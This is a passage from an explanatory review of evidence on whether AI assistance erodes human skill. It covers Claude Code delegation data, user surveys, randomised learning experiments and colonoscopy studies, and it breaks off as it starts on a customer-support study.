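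In a separate sample of actions that agents took through the API, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. People seem to have been less involved when the work was harder to follow, though complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, and only 0.8% of all the actions appeared irreversible.

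### Which decisions people keep

People who use Claude Code hand over more of the execution than the planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

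Users with more expertise handed over more work at a time. A typical novice prompt set off about five actions and 600 words of output, while a typical expert prompt set off about twelve actions and 3,200 words. Expert sessions also ended in confirmed success about twice as often. But the classifier judged expertise partly by how precisely people framed their directions, and precise directions would help Claude do more no matter who wrote them.

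Delegation can be a sign of competence, since an expert who can specify a job exactly and recognise a bad result is in a good position to hand it over. Bainbridge's question is whether that competence lasts once the work is delegated. If programmers learned to plan software by writing it, those who now plan but delegate the writing may slowly lose the knowledge their plans depend on, and newcomers may never acquire it. But if people can learn and maintain planning skills by planning, this division of work could last. Session records can't settle the question, because they show who made each decision, not whether the user could have made the decisions they delegated.

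Users also examine some requests much more closely than others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Most of the permission requests were probably for safe, routine commands, which would partly explain the high approval rate. But a person who clicks "approve" dozens of times a day easily slips into nominal participation. In a quarter of interactive sessions, users had switched off the permission checks before starting.

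Anthropic responded by changing the default. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and small-team plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it flags as risky. Users who had chosen another default could keep it. In October the company announced the same change for most of its other apps. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the default moved from level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves, to roughly level 7, where it acts and keeps the human informed. Auto-approval rates are now a poor measure of drift, because a rise from now on will largely reflect Anthropic's decision.

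The volume of output may push people the same way. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Many had started building tools to monitor the agents. An employee with that much to read stops reading most of it, whether or not she trusts it.

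### What people want to delegate

People's stated wishes are more cautious than the coding data might suggest. Between April and July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). They wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, from booking travel to coping with emotional distress, and each person rated one scenario from each area. The main question was, if an AI system could do the task completely, "how much of the task would you want it to do?"

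Across 2,601 ratings, people wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of cases, a lot of it in 25.8%, a moderate amount in 25.6%, a little in 17.7% and none in 16.0%. They wanted to hand over the entire task much more often in communication scenarios (25.3%) than in workplace (11.1%) or mental health scenarios (10.0%). In mental health scenarios, 31.8% of answers were "none".

People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task than people who had not, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 4, after the researchers controlled for trust, demographics and other factors. This could reflect drift, or people may have first tried AI on the tasks they were happiest to give away. Trust was more strongly associated with the amount of automation people wanted, which was 0.47 points higher for each extra point of trust in the AI on a five-point scale.

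People who wanted at least some AI involvement also described in their own words how it should work. About 66% of the usable answers asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task, and a quarter asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and treat it as a common preference. Only 8.8% of answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. Others may have taken that right for granted, or fewer people may care about it than the quotations suggest.

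Wheeler and colleagues cite an audit by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 occupations, in which workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary. They may not act on these preferences, however.

### What users report about effort and skill

Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers in 2025 about their use of generative AI. According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary, those with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. This could mean that trust leads people to check less, or that they sensibly put in less effort when a tool does a job well and leaves less to correct. Distinguishing these explanations would require data on whether the confident workers let more errors through, which self-reported effort does not measure.

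In its Economic Index Survey, launched in April 2026, Anthropic asked its users about skill and linked their answers to records of how they used Claude. The linked sample has about 9,700 respondents and excludes infrequent users. About 30% of respondents work in computing or mathematical jobs, and only 12% are women. For each person, Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions and calculated the share that were automated.

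Most respondents said that they learned more with AI (68%) and that it had made their skills more valuable (57%). The heaviest delegators were about as likely as everyone else to report learning more, were more likely to think that AI had raised the market value of their skills, and were more optimistic about pay and job security. If delegation were visibly eroding people's abilities, this group should have been more pessimistic. Enthusiasts may both delegate more and answer more positively, although the link between delegation and optimism barely changed when Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude.

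People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year of work for the share of their tasks that AI could do entirely on its own. Respondents most often named judgement and an understanding of context as things AI would never be able to do. The experienced workers may be right about their jobs, but beginners may also be unable to see the parts of a job that they have not yet learned. A beginner who hands those parts over to AI is the most likely candidate for never-skilling.

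Anthropic says that the survey does not rule out skill erosion, because people's skills can fade even as those skills grow more valuable and people feel that they are learning. A programmer may learn a great deal about directing agents but forget how to find a bug unaided, and could still truthfully report learning more. Mis-skilling would also look like learning in such a survey. Usage records do not show whether skills have eroded either, since they cover people only while they are using Claude, and a user who could no longer write the blog post alone would leave the same record as one who could.

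## Controlled experiments on performance after AI help is withdrawn

To find out what people can still do alone after using AI, researchers usually assign them at random to do some work with or without it, then give everyone the same test without AI. Since the groups should start out alike except for chance differences, a reliable difference in test results can be attributed to what happened between assignment and the test.

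It is harder to tell whether the difference reflects missed learning, lost skill or lower effort. Suppose two groups of trainee claims officers each score 60% on a set of old files. After a month, the group that practised alone scores 75%, and the group that practised with the system scores 66% without it. The second group has improved, but it has *missed learning* that unaided practice would have given it, and enough of this over the years would amount to never-skilling. If its score had dropped to 50% instead, its members might have *lost skill*, or they might still be able to settle the files but no longer bother to try, which is *lower effort*. To tell these apart, an experiment needs a comparable test before the AI phase and some sign of effort, such as how many questions people leave blank, but few experiments have both.

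Many researchers report results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much scores vary between people. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 SD moves an average student to about the 58th percentile.

### Fractions and reading questions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three of these experiments, with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The control group had no help at any point. Participants in both groups could skip problems, and their pay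 didn't depend on how many they solved.

The second experiment used fractions again, with changes to the method. The third used reading comprehension questions, and participants answered five with or without AI, then three without it. The table shows the results for the last three problems in each experiment.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
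|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is unreliable. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to limit the study to people who could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass that filter by copying from GPT-5. As a result, 185 of the 191 people in the AI group stayed in the analysis, compared with 120 of the 163 controls.

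If the AI group had lost people at the same rate as the control group, roughly 44 more of them would have left. If those 44 solved none of the last three problems, the other 141 must have averaged about 75%, which would leave no gap between the groups. That is the extreme case, but it means that the first experiment shows little by itself.

Liu and colleagues corrected this problem in the second experiment. Everyone began with three easy problems and no help, and the researchers used that pretest to decide whom to exclude. They excluded similar shares of the two groups, 11.7% and 12.9%. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the pretest problems, and removed it at the same point that the other group lost GPT-5. The gap in problems solved shrank to six points but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping was no longer significant, since chance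 alone would produce one at least that large about 24% of the time.

The case that AI reduces persistence therefore depends heavily on the reading experiment, in which both differences were significant. In that experiment, the AI group skipped only roughly 20 questions in total and the control group two or three. Liu and colleagues counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

These people are unlikely to have lost a skill in fifteen minutes. Missed practice better explains part of the gap. The control group had just worked through similar problems by hand and had seen the correct solution after each mistake. One of the three fraction problems in the final test was a repeat from the practice phase. Lower effort probably explains another part. Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so the extra skipping could account for up to half of the gap in each fraction experiment. The rest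 came from wrong answers, which people also give when they aren't trying.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. Annoyance might have the same effect, since losing an AI that supplies every answer is more disappointing than losing three worked examples, and participants earned nothing extra for continuing. The test also came immediately after the AI phase, so the effect might have faded within an hour.

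### Why differences by style of use are hard to interpret

After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used GPT-5. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the AI, solved 89% and skipped 7%.

People chose how to use the AI, so the results don't establish that asking for answers does the damage and asking for hints is safe. The 37 non-users did the practice problems without AI, just as the control group did, yet they solved 89% of the test problems against the control group's 77%. The AI can hardly have caused that difference. Luck may have played a part in such a small group, but people who turn down ready-made answers are probably also better at fractions or keener to do them. The same self-selection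 would lower the scores of the people who asked for answers, whatever effect the AI had on them.

Liu and colleagues point out that all these groups did about equally well on the pretest. But its three easy problems were a poor measure of who would persist with a hard one. The test was also harder than the pretest, so the fall of 11 percentage points in the answer-seekers' success rate between the two is not clear evidence of lost skill.

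*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) varied the cost of requesting AI help with logic puzzles. People requested help more often when the cost was lower. Those who asked for help did worse once it was withdrawn, and those who put in more independent effort gained more ability. But participants still chose whether to ask, so these last two findings could reflect differences between the participants rather than effects of help or effort.

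### An open chatbot and a guided tutor

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomising the kind of help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment that did so with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students. According to PsyPost, it ran in about fifty classrooms at a large school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised with "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used "GPT Tutor", whose prompts made it give teacher-designed hints instead of full solutions. A third group practised without AI.

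Practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On a later exam taken without AI, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had never had AI (about 50 if the others averaged 60). The GPT Tutor group did not do significantly worse than the students who had never had AI, but Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that it did not do significantly better either.

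The students were practising material from their course, so the 17% probably reflects missed learning. Bastani and colleagues found that students used the open chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. The guided tutor largely prevented the harm, but its users did not do detectably better on the exam despite their large gains in practice.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that among 97 people who had AI help, those who did better with it tended to do worse afterwards without it (rank correlation −0.31). As a group, the assisted participants had no reliable advantage once they worked alone.

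### Programmers and consultants with unfamiliar work

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something new on the job. They recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Then they all took a quiz without AI.

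The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 controls did not. Some people spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions to the assistant, which used up the time it saved them.

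The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. The median was three errors without AI and one with it. If this explanation is right, the assistant removed the experience that teaches people to find faults in code, including AI-written code.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six styles.

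| Style of use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

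The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the control group and took no longer. The four who fully delegated were fastest but learned little. The four who kept asking the AI to fix their code were slowest and learned least, so they can't have been trading knowledge for speed. However, a programmer who is already struggling is likely to keep asking for fixes and then fail the quiz, even if the AI did no harm. Each group had only two to seven people, so these patterns are hypotheses for later experiments to test.

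These programmers were experienced but new to Trio, so they had no Trio skill to lose. They also had little reason to learn it, because Shen and Tamkin paid a flat $150 and told everyone to finish as fast as possible. A programmer who has to maintain the code next month might use the same assistant quite differently.

It is hard to stop participants in online experiments from secretly using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings reduced this only to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use other AI tools, but secret use in either group could have distorted their results.

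In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested Boston Consulting Group consultants on data science problems outside their normal work. Of the 986 consultants in the trial, 487 submitted work; the paper's summary gives the sample as 573. One group had ChatGPT and brief training in it. The control group had training in Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and similar resources. Each consultant attempted two of three 90-minute tasks, which the designers had made too hard for ChatGPT to solve alone.

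The ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the ChatGPT group knew more. They compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which gives its wearer strength only while it is on.

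This result is milder than Shen and Tamkin's. The consultants with ChatGPT do not seem to have learned less than their colleagues, and they got far more done, so an employer who needs a coding task finished this week might be well satisfied. But they became worse than the control group at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, which is worrying because people who overrate a tool are less likely to check it when they should.

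### Experiments in which AI improved later unaided work

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit from an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use any generative AI tool, and about 70% of those did. The others had the web and the library. Everyone then took a short test without help. About a week later, without warning, they had to take another test and write another essay, again without help.

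On the first test, students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points above the control group's 56.3%, a gain of 0.28 SD. A week later they scored 3.9 points above the control group's 50.0%, a gain of 0.21 SD, and graders rated their unaided essays 0.24 SD higher. These delayed results fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07 and 0.08). Some students broke the rules on the first test, more often in the AI group. The first-test gain falls to 0.15 SD without the students who admitted it, and to 0.24 SD without those whom proctors caught. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so rule-breaking there could not have distorted the delayed results, though they are less precise.

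One explanation is that the AI group spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, though both groups worked for about the same time overall. Contractor and Reyes describe AI access as a combination of a tutor, which makes each minute of study more productive, and a writer, which removes a reason to study because the essay will be good anyway. Most students in this experiment used it as a tutor, but seven only had it do the work for them. These seven students' first essays were rated 1.5 SD above the control group's, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote alone. This is weak evidence because the students were few and chose to delegate, but it is what one would expect if their first essays depended little on what they knew.

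Law students showed a similar benefit in a randomised trial at the University of Minnesota, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz had students synthesise legal materials, apply the rules to a problem and revise their analysis. Students who used AI early on worked faster and better at that stage, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. They also did better later without it, according to *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the American Arbitration Association's interview with Schwarcz. They may have become better at legal reasoning, or they may have reached the later stage with a clearer account of the law. The trial had only about 100 students, and the comparison group also used AI, as a final editor, according to the site Midwest Frontier AI.

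The largest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), also had favourable results. It followed 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and mathematics courses. The researchers invited instructors to design their own AI tools, such as coaches that ask questions, practice tutors and simulated clients to interview. They randomly chose which classes would use the tools at once and which would wait a term. They then compared each class's exam results with those of earlier years. Students took the exams without AI, and most of the exams were on paper under supervision.

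Hamsa Bastani, who had led the Turkish experiment, was also one of the researchers on this trial. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. Scores rose by 0.32 SD relative to the waiting classes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect could be slight or very large. Instructors who had just rebuilt part of their course may also have taught it with more energy, and the trial can't separate that from the effect of the AI. Students in the waiting classes could presumably use ordinary chatbots on their own, in which case the trial compared AI use planned by a teacher with students' own use of AI.

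Several trials of AI tutors in schools and test preparation point the same way.

- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) covers British pupils revising for science exams. Those with an AI tutor scored 13.95 marks on a later test, against 11.39 for those who revised as usual. But 31% of the pupils never took that test, and more of them dropped out of the control group.
- The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, found that 165 pupils did at least as well with an AI mathematics tutor as with human ones. Human tutors checked every message before the AI's pupils saw it, and approved 76% with little or no change.
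- *StudentBench* (2026) reports equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. It counts two methods as equivalent if they differ by less than 0.25 SD, a margin as wide as many of the effects in these experiments.
- *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people, in which mathematics help written by ChatGPT produced a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for no help at all.

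### Why the results differ

Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 SD from AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI help generally damages learning. But many of those studies tested specially designed tutors, so the average is weak evidence about people who spend the day using a chatbot that writes the finished product.

The design of the help matters. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave everyone the same AI tool but randomly steered some people to use it for learning, for example by making it withhold answers or by requiring them to take notes. Steering raised later test scores in four of them. The practice problems that accompany the help also matter. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), all 770 students analyzed, at ten high schools in Taipei,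 had the same chatbot for a five-month programming course. Those whose practice problems adapted to their progress scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam without AI than those who got a fixed sequence.

People's goals may matter just as much. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a draw for $100 prizes. Shen and Tamkin asked participants to work quickly, and Liu and colleagues paid the same for a skipped problem as for a solved one. Perhaps people use AI to learn when they expect to need the knowledge, and otherwise use it just to finish the task. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this. Researchers could test it by warning a random half of the participants that an unaided test is coming.

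People's own impressions don't reliably show which of these is happening. Most of the Claude users in Anthropic's survey believed that they learned more with AI. Shen and Tamkin's AI users correctly reported learning less than the control group. Contractor and Reyes's AI users scored better than the control group but rated their knowledge no higher. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people who had received AI help rated their success in the unaided round more highly than the control group did, though they had no reliable advantage.

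### Established experts

Hardly any of these experiments could have detected deskilling in the strict sense of losing a skill one already has. The Turkish students, the programmers and the consultants were all working on material they had not mastered, so AI help could at most have kept them from learning it. Most of Liu and colleagues' participants had presumably learned fractions at school, but a few minutes of copying answers can't show what years of disuse would do to that skill.

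An experiment with professional patent lawyers is an exception, and its result goes against the fear of deskilling. According to Contractor and Reyes, Autor and colleagues found that senior lawyers did better on later unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not. Senior lawyers may know enough to recognise and adopt what is good in a draft. The AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* shows that the researchers worked with firms that draft patents for Google, and that the group sizes depended partly on Google's hopes of gaining users for the product. The planned laboratory part had two rounds of drafting, which can show whether experts learn something from an AI, but Bainbridge's argument is about what happens when they stop doing the work for a long time.

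*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skill formation across the population, because experiments have measured independent ability only in narrow groups and settings. Fan proposes linking consenting users' AI usage records to regular tests they take without AI, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. A study of experts would have to begin before they adopted the AI and continue for months or years. Research on experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies comes closer to this but lacks random assignment.

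## Studies of AI in colonoscopy, customer support and programming

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. One purpose is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas. Some never come into view, and others appear on the screen but the doctor doesn't recognise them.

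Hospitals judge this skill by the *adenoma detection rate* (ADR), the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Guidelines set a minimum of 25%, and doctors in the United States now aim for 35%. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, probably because a high rate reflects a thorough inspection. But the rate also depends on the patients, since older people and men have more adenomas.

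The AI systems in these studies analyse the video as the doctor works and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp, which is any growth on the lining of the colon, including an adenoma. The doctor still steers the camera, judges what is in the box and removes the growth, so the AI is only assisting. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. If a hospital uses AI for only some procedures, researchers can use the others to measure how well doctors perform on real patients without it.

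### Three studies of practising doctors

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after a period of using AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied, over three years, a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms.

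| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2021 to March 2022 | November 2021 to June 2025 | January 2021 to December 2023 |
| Doctors | 19, each with over 2,000 past colonoscopies | 6 with over 1,000 and 7 with 100 to 1,000 | Doctors at one centre, excluding novices |
| Procedures analysed | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, of which 1,739 with AI | 4,712, half of them with AI |
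| AI use at the time of the unaided procedures | Continuing in other procedures | Over | Continuing in other procedures |
| Outcome | ADR | Share of procedures finding a polyp of at least 5 mm | Trend in ADR |
| Patients with inflammatory bowel disease | Excluded | Included | Excluded |

In Poland, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) without AI assistance fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors had 28 years' experience on average, so the study is much closer to a test of deskilling in the strict sense than an experiment on students learning something new is. In a comment published with the study and quoted by Healthcare in Europe, Omer Ahmad of University College London called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

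Pedersen and colleagues found no such fall in Norway. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, with no statistically significant differences. The less experienced doctors had a statistically significant improvement with AI, from 31.9% to 39.5%, and then dropped to 36.3% without it.

The rise of more than four points in that last figure mostly reflects which doctors did the procedures, rather than a lasting improvement. Three of the seven less experienced doctors, all with below-average rates at the start, did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the final phase. If every doctor had kept the same rate as before AI, the group's rate in the final phase would still have risen to about 35.8%. Pedersen and colleagues' statistical model, which allows for differences between doctors, shows almost no change.

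Okumura and colleagues tracked each group of doctors with a running score that rises when results are better than expected. In unassisted procedures, doctors whose ADR was at least 25% before AI kept improving over the three years, but those who started below 25% did not change significantly.

### Other explanations for the fall in Poland

Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who kept working without AI, so other changes over those months could have lowered the rate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Sánchez grades the finding as a "signal", his term for results that rest on a single study or on a design open to this kind of distortion.

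Chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall, since chance alone would produce a change this large across the whole group less than 1% of the time. A doctor quoted by The Hospitalist said that his own ADR might vary by 8% or more at random in such a small dataset. He is right about any one doctor, because the 19 doctors averaged only about 42 unassisted procedures each before AI arrived and 34 after.

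The recorded differences between patients don't explain the fall either. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have pushed the rate up, and adjusting for sex, age and other factors made the estimated effect slightly larger.

Unrecorded differences between patients are harder to rule out. After the centres introduced AI, they assigned procedures to it by examination date. Zhou points out that Budzyń and colleagues do not make clear whether all the later patients examined without AI were assigned this way. If staff moved some patients who seemed likely to have polyps onto AI days, the detection rate without AI would have fallen even if the doctors were no worse at finding polyps.

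The doctors may also have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, and a quicker inspection would find fewer adenomas even if the doctor's skill had not changed. Changed viewing habits could have had a similar effect. Zhou describes an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when AI was marking polyps. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI to mark polyps might keep searching less of the screen when the AI is off. Three months seems long enough to form such a habit, and perhaps also to lose it.

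Even if AI caused the whole fall, patients as a group might not be worse off. Suppose AI raises ADR by 8 points when it is on, as in the meta-analysis, and its use lowers ADR by 6 points when it is off. A hospital would then find adenomas in more patients overall than it would without AI if it used AI in more than about 43% of procedures. The 8-point figure may be too high. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unassisted work had already suffered from using it. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking which doctors in those trials had used AI before.

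### How far the studies conflict

Researchers often express such changes as odds ratios. The odds of finding an adenoma are the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one, so an ADR of 28.4% corresponds to odds of about 0.40. An odds ratio below 1 means the odds fell after AI.

The odds ratio for Poland was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), which means a fall of between 2 and 11 points from 28.4%. For the experienced doctors in Norway it was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), which means anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. Both intervals include an odds ratio of 0.8, which would take a doctor from 28% to about 24%, so the two studies are compatible with the same modest decline in both countries. If the true effects were identical, chance would produce a gap at least this large between the estimates about 7% of the time.

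The comparison is rough because only the Polish figure is adjusted for differences between patients. The studies also measured different outcomes. Pedersen and colleagues counted polyps of at least 5 mm because doctors can record them without waiting for a laboratory. AI mainly helps with smaller growths, so a doctor who came to rely on it might stop noticing 3 mm adenomas, and the Norwegian measure would not show the change. The Polish results are consistent with this explanation, since ADR fell while advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per procedure. However, advanced adenomas were so rare that their number could have fallen by half without the study detecting it.

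The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had little reason to depend on AI, since it did not improve their detection. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some were reluctant to use it and report that some doctors found its sound alert disturbing.

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the different results to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when they did the unassisted ones, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so a loss of skill might fade once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital that decides to give up AI, but not one whose system suddenly breaks down, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones. The Polish design is therefore more relevant for judging how well doctors would work if AI failed.

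The Japanese results don't fit this explanation well. Doctors there alternated between AI-assisted and unassisted procedures for three years, and their unassisted detection did not decline. Perhaps working half the time without AI gave them enough practice. But Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may also improve naturally over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill. Okumura and colleagues had no comparison group that never used AI, so they can't tell how much the doctors would have improved without it.

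### Cancers and small adenomas

Researchers dispute what the Japanese results show about the AI's effect while it is on. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that Okumura and colleagues had recorded more serious growths in the procedures without AI, including 31 invasive cancers against 16 with AI. They suggest that the AI's boxes may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

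Okumura and colleagues answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small and that the overall rates of advanced growths were similar (4.1% with AI and 4.7% without). The cancers averaged about 20 mm across, too large for AI to make much difference to whether a doctor sees them. They think it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some unmeasured way.

Their point about size is persuasive. But if patients in the rooms without AI did have more disease, the doctors there also had more to find, which would make unassisted detection look better than it was. This hidden difference would matter less for the three-year trend if it stayed constant.

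Henry and East also question whether ADR means the same thing when doctors use AI. It predicts later cancers because it reflects how carefully a doctor inspects the bowel, but a doctor whose AI points out an extra 2 mm adenoma hasn't necessarily inspected more carefully. A review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. ADR in unassisted procedures still depends on the doctor's own inspection, so a fall in it may matter more than an equal rise with AI.

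### Doctors who trained with AI

Orzeszko and colleagues looked for effects of AI on doctors who had not yet learned colonoscopy. At one centre in Poland, three doctors trained with AI and three without, each completing at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then examined each doctor's first 1,000 unassisted procedures after qualifying.

The AI-trained doctors did better than the others, whereas never-skilling would have made them do worse. Their adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 35.5%, against 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile growths, which are flat and hard to see (12.5% against 7.1%). They appear to have spent about a minute longer inspecting, though 38% of the inspection times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues think trainees learned to look closely and check what they saw because of the frequent alerts, including the false ones.

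This result is less firm than the 6,000 patients make it look, because only six doctors took part and the researchers don't describe assigning them at random to the two kinds of training. In Norway, the less experienced doctors' rates before AI ranged from 22% to 46%. If trainees in Poland vary even half as much, two groups of three could easily differ by five points for reasons unrelated to AI. The doctors also had several different mentors. Pedersen and colleagues found that AI helped less experienced doctors, who had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, only while it was on.

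### Customer support during AI outages

Evidence that people learn from AI at work comes from a company whose AI sometimes broke down. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large business software company, most of them in the Philippines. Starting in late 2020, some agents got an AI assistant that suggested replies and links to technical documents, which they could edit or ignore. The developers had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

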